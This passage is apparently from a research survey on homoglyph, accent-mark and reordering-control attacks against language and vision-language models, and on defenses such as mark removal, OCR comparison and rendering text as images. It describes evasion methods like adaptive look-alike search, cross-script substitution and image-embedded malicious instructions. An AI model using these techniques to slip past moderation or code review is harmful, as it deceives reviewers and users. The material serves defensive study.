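In program code, two variable names that look identical can refer to different things. Reordering controls are even more dangerous. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes using them to write programs that appear to do one thing to a reviewer but do another when run. The technique, called Trojan Source, worked in twelve languages, including C, Java and Python, and its disclosure led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories.

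An AI system that reviewed an image of such a program would see the same misleading version that a human reviewer sees. Rendering the text corrects the translation in the bank transfer example, but in code it hides the control characters that reveal the attack. A model that reads the stored text at least receives those characters, though it may not interpret them correctly. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested how GPT models understand code that contains homoglyphs, invisible characters, reordering controls or backspaces.

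### Removing the marks

The simplest defense against the 2023 attack is to delete combining marks before rendering the text. Boucher and colleagues recommend this and say it fully prevents the attack, but they did not test it. It should work perfectly against their own altered texts, since all 73 marks fall within the range of codepoints they propose to delete.

A determined attacker would have other options. The range covers 112 codepoints, while the paper counts 256 combining marks in Unicode. Ready-made accented letters are also outside it. Whether the cleaning catches them depends on the order of the steps:

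- If the program first splits accented letters into letter and mark, it removes every common accent, including the real ones in French or Turkish.
- If it first merges letters and marks where a ready-made character exists, it preserves real accents. But it also preserves an attacker's ü in "tüb".

For English, splitting first is the obvious choice, and a similar cleaning step tested by Rusert and colleagues undid most of VIPER's damage. For languages that need accents, a program could instead limit the marks per letter or allow only the combinations that the language uses. That would stop stacked marks but not single, plausible ones.

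### Training on marks and fonts

Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training where marks carry meaning, but they did not test this either. Earlier results suggest it might help. Training on altered text produced VELMo's best results, and PIXEL tagged look-alikes accurately after fine-tuning on them. Training on several fonts might also make a model less sensitive to small changes in shape.

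None of those experiments let the attacker search again after the model was retrained. A model may learn to ignore the marks it was trained on and still fail on new combinations, so a fair test would need to repeat the whole attack on the retrained model. Boucher and colleagues also warn that a model trained to read through heavy marking may confidently read text that people can no longer decipher.

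Rendering needs as much care as training. Models such as TrOCR accept images of a fixed size, so the software has to split long texts. Splitting a word removes helpful context and can add a false space. The font, type size and splitting rule all affect the model's input, and Boucher and colleagues argue that developers should publish them with the model.

### Comparing the two readings

A defender who receives text can use both its codepoints and its appearance by rendering the text, reading the image with OCR and comparing the result with the original. If the stored text has a Cyrillic а where OCR returns a Latin a, the software can detect the substitution, even though a purely visual model can't tell the two letters apart. The same check would flag the reversed account number and the disguised program code.

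The comparison should also make attacks on OCR less useful. If combining marks cause TrOCR to garble a word, its output no longer matches the stored text, and the mismatch is a warning. To avoid detection, an attacker would need marks that mislead the main model while OCR still transcribes both the text and the marks correctly.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Tesseract misread enough clean text to lower translation scores by 6.2%, and each of those errors would look like an attack. Newer OCR models may also correct unusual spellings without any indication. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests for this by having models transcribe pages with about 5% of the characters altered. For homoglyphs alone, comparing a string with its skeleton from Unicode's confusables table takes less computation and avoids reading errors, but it covers only the look-alikes in the table.

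Neither of the two attack papers made such a comparison. The nearest evidence comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), in which images containing malicious instructions succeeded against three leading models 47% to 85% of the time. Also giving the models an OCR transcription, with a warning not to follow instructions in it, reduced the success rate to between 5% and 21%. *Repeat-After-Me* optimized the images against the undefended models and did not adapt them to the defense, an omission that had also made OCR look so strong in 2021.

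## Large vision-language models given text as images

The visual defenses described so far needed models built or trained for rendered text. Many general-purpose language models now accept images and can read the words in them. In these vision-language models, an image encoder turns patches of an image into embeddings, and a language model processes those embeddings along with any text tokens. A defender could render a suspicious message as an image and give the model the image instead of the characters.

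As with the earlier systems, exact homoglyphs leave the image unchanged. It remains an open question how much rendering text as images reduces performance on ordinary text, and whether large models need this defense.

### SeeTok

Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, adapted existing vision-language models to take their input as rendered text. They tested their method, SeeTok, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model from Alibaba. It works in four steps:

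1. The software draws the text in 7-pixel type on a strip 14 pixels high and 3,584 pixels wide.
2. The image encoder cuts the strip into 256 square patches. In English, an average patch covers about 1.1 of Qwen's text tokens.
3. A small network called the projector merges every four neighboring patches into one embedding, which leaves 64.
4. The language model processes the embeddings and writes its answer in ordinary text tokens.

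A full strip therefore carries about 256 × 1.1 = 282 text tokens in 64 embeddings, a ratio of 4.4. Xing and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.43 on the TriviaQA question set. Total computation fell by 70.5%, and the time to answer fell from 5.0 to 3.3 seconds.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL could read the images but often failed to follow instructions in them. Xing and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 658,000 instructions rendered as images, with the answers as text. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

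| Benchmark | Text input | Images, before tuning | Images, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41.9 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| Natural Questions | 29.3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| PopQA | 24.6 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 61.9 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 28.8 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| Average | 37.3 | 27.3 | 37.8 |

The averages are nearly equal only because of the large gain on SST-5. Without SST-5, text input leads by 39.4 to 36.1. The SST-5 gain may also come more from the training data than from the images. When the researchers tuned two versions on the same 145,000 instructions, the image version scored 32.8 and the text version 30.0. They did not tune a text version on the full set.

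The SeeTok robustness test altered MMLU questions with ECES, the VIPER setting that swaps letters for accented forms, such as ê for e. It used rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per character, with no training on altered text. SeeTok lost markedly less accuracy than the text model at every rate. The losses appear only in a graph, and they are hard to interpret.

SeeTok starts 9.4 points lower, so it comes out ahead only if the text model loses over 9.4 points more than SeeTok does. SeeTok can also lose fewer points before reaching chance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, which is about 28 points below SeeTok's clean score and 37 below the text model's. ECES is also easy to reverse, as rule-based recovery showed in 2019. If rule-based recovery worked here too, the text model would score close to 61.9%, well above SeeTok's 52.5% on unaltered questions.

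Two other results are more encouraging for a defender. Rendering text in Arial or Georgia, which were not in SeeTok's training data, changed its MMLU score by less than half a point, whereas PIXEL was sensitive to fonts. The tuned model can also still process ordinary text. The version trained on 145,000 rendered instructions scored 62.3% on MMLU with the questions given as text. One model could therefore process most messages as text and only the suspicious ones as images.

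Instructions placed in images are a separate risk. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found in *Render Before Reading* that models follow them less readily than instructions given as text, but that fine-tuning on rendered instructions, as SeeTok does, reduces this difference.

### What models lose when all input becomes pixels

Lyu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *PixelWorld*, gave five vision-language models the same questions as text and as images, without fine-tuning the models. GPT-4o scored only 0.6 points lower with images than with text on ARC, a set of school science questions, and less than 5 points lower on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. It scored over 25 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that requires more reasoning. The small Qwen2-VL-2B scored 22 points lower on ARC.

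Cleanly rendered text would probably cause smaller losses, because Lyu and colleagues varied the type size and added visual noise to imitate camera images, which a defender rendering the text has no reason to do. The models also date from 2024. In SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of Chinese moderation, ten newer models averaged 64.4% on unaltered posts given as text and 64.3% on the same posts given as images. However, moderating a short post takes less reasoning than answering an MMLU-Pro question, so newer models may still do worse with images on harder tasks.

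Rendering also made the model slower in *PixelWorld*, but faster with SeeTok. Qwen2-VL-7B took 8,089 seconds to complete SuperGLUE from text and 24,690 seconds from images, about three times as long. Skipping blank patches cut the image time to 18,051 seconds but lowered the score from 59.4% to 58.2%. The score from text was 64.7%. Layout probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. SeeTok packs 7-pixel letters into a thin strip, while *PixelWorld* used 15- to 25-point type on images at least 512 pixels wide and 256 high.

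### One page in text tokens and image tokens

Two systems from October 2025 render text as images to save computation. A language model compares the tokens in its input with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. If an image represents a page with a tenth of the tokens, the model needs about a hundredth of the comparisons, though the image encoder adds computation of its own.

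In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how few image tokens a model needs to transcribe a page of text. Their model resizes a page to 640 by 640 pixels and cuts it into 1,600 patches, which a compressor reduces to 100 tokens. On the 14 test pages that contained 900 to 1,000 text tokens, the model's transcription precision was 96.8% with 100 image tokens and 85.9% with 64.

The table compares ways of giving a model a page of 950 text tokens. The SeeTok and Glyph figures are based on the compression ratios their developers report, and the last row is an average for page images in a different benchmark.

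| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Text | 950 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 512 × 512 pixels | 64 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 640 × 640 pixels | 100 |
| SeeTok | about 214 |
| Glyph | about 240–320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with a full-size page image | 3,949 |

An image of a page can thus take a fifteenth as many tokens as the text, or four times as many. A defender who uploads page images to a general model may use closer to four times as many.

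Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Glyph*, wanted to fit longer documents into a model's limited input. The novel *Jane Eyre* takes about 240,000 text tokens, too many for a model with room for 128,000, but only about 80,000 image tokens. An automated search picked the font, spacing and page size that best balanced accuracy against compression. The price of compression shows up in their results on Ruler, a test of finding and combining information in long documents:

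| Resolution (dots per inch) | Average compression | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0× | 72.2% |
| 96 | 2.2× | 91.2% |
| 120 | 1.2× | 94.7% |

Text models of similar size scored between 86% and 89%. Glyph scored higher than they did at 96 dots per inch while using half the tokens, but much lower at the highest compression. Cheng and colleagues left one Ruler task out of these scores because it involves long random identifiers, whose characters vision-language models often misread or misorder.

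### Compression is not homoglyph robustness

Neither DeepSeek-OCR's compression tests nor Glyph's main experiments altered any characters. *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning* (2026) presents Pixel Linguist II, an image encoder trained on rendered text in many languages. It stays accurate after losing 80% of its image tokens. With 40% of the tokens kept, it outperforms the full Qwen2.5 encoder on tasks that combine the image encoder with a language model. These results also concern compression, which is a different problem from look-alike characters.

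Compression removes detail from an image of the correct text, whereas an exact homoglyph leaves the image unchanged and an accent adds a small detail that the model should ignore. Low resolution could help with accents, since ê and e look more alike when the accent is only a pixel or two, but it would also make c look more like e and 1 more like l. A model that handles heavy compression well may be guessing unclear letters from context, as Liang and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-OCR suggested.

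Vision-language models can recover a disguised word by guessing from context, but this guessing also makes their transcriptions unreliable. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested models on images in which the printed spelling differed from the conventional one. When the change split or merged letters, as with "rn" for "m", the models read the printed text correctly 50% of the time and returned the conventional word 39% of the time. In ten images where "i" replaced "l", they returned the conventional word 60% of the time. Returning the conventional word helps a moderation system when that word is the insult the attacker disguised, but it doesn't help a system that checks web addresses or passwords.

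### Large models without images

Rendering text as images is worthwhile only if large models handle homoglyphs badly as text. On ordinary English documents, a visual defense can improve the strongest models by almost nothing, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly interpreted even paultendo's most heavily altered texts. The much smaller models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested on easy questions performed only mildly worse on average.

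Models do worse when a few characters decide the answer. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes a basic adaptive attack for finding such cases. The attacker asks a chatbot to identify various look-alikes and uses one that people can read but the chatbot can't. Giving the chatbot the text as an image might help, because the look-alike still resembles the original character, but the study doesn't report success rates for text or image input.

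Replacing look-alike characters with the originals from a lookup table takes less computation than rendering text as images. If the table covers the attack, the model receives the original text at its original token length. Rendering would also avoid the extra tokens that look-alikes cause, but it would bring the accuracy losses described above. None of these studies put a recovery step in front of a current large model, so its benefit there is only inferred from how it works.

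### The same posts as text and as images

SinoGlyphBench comes closest to directly comparing text and image input on current models. Wang and colleagues altered 157 Chinese posts and gave them to ten models both as text and as images in large, clear type. One alteration split characters into their parts, turning 加 into 力口. The other, cross-script substitution, split characters and also replaced parts with look-alikes from other scripts, turning 加 into the two Japanese letters カロ.

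For each model, the table shows the share of its correct verdicts on the original posts that stayed the same after the heaviest alteration. The averages cover the ten models that accept images.

| Model | Cross-script: text | Cross-script: image | Split: text | Split: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6% | 59.6% | 63.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 72.8% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
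| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.4% | 85.3% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 76.1% | 83.0% | 71.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 43.3% | 52.5% | 51.9% | 57.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 66.3% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 76.9% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 76.6% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Average | 67.0% | 74.1% | 76.5% | 70.2% |

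On average, images improved results by 7 points on cross-script substitution and worsened them by 6 points on split characters. Each percentage is based on only about 100 verdicts, so small differences for a single model mean little. However, eight of the ten models did better with images on cross-script substitution, probably because カ and 力 are unrelated tokens but look nearly the same. With split characters, the text version already contains familiar Chinese characters that a model can put back together. An image keeps the parts side by side, but seven of the ten models still did worse with it.

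Warning the models in the prompt that the text might be deliberately disguised gave much of the benefit of using images and took fewer resources. With the warning, the models kept 71.4% of their correct verdicts on cross-script text, up from 67.0%. Unlike images, the warning also helped with split characters, raising the average from 76.5% to 79.9%. On cross-script text, GPT-5.5 gained about as much from the warning (76.8%) as from images without one (76.1%).

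The image results also depended on the font. For the two Intern models with the warning, switching from a sans-serif to serif font cut the share of verdicts kept on cross-script images from 76.5% to 63.3%. SeeTok's stability across fonts may therefore not extend to altered text.

Wang and colleagues did not test character recovery. A table that maps カ to 力 and ロ to 口 would turn cross-script text into split characters. When given split characters as text, the models kept 76.5% of their correct verdicts, slightly more than the 74.1% they kept when given cross-script text as images. Software applying the table would have to leave genuine Japanese unchanged.

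Neither SeeTok's tests nor SinoGlyphBench compares the two routes on English text with Cyrillic look-alikes. SeeTok's tests used accents and one small model, and SinoGlyphBench covers only Chinese.
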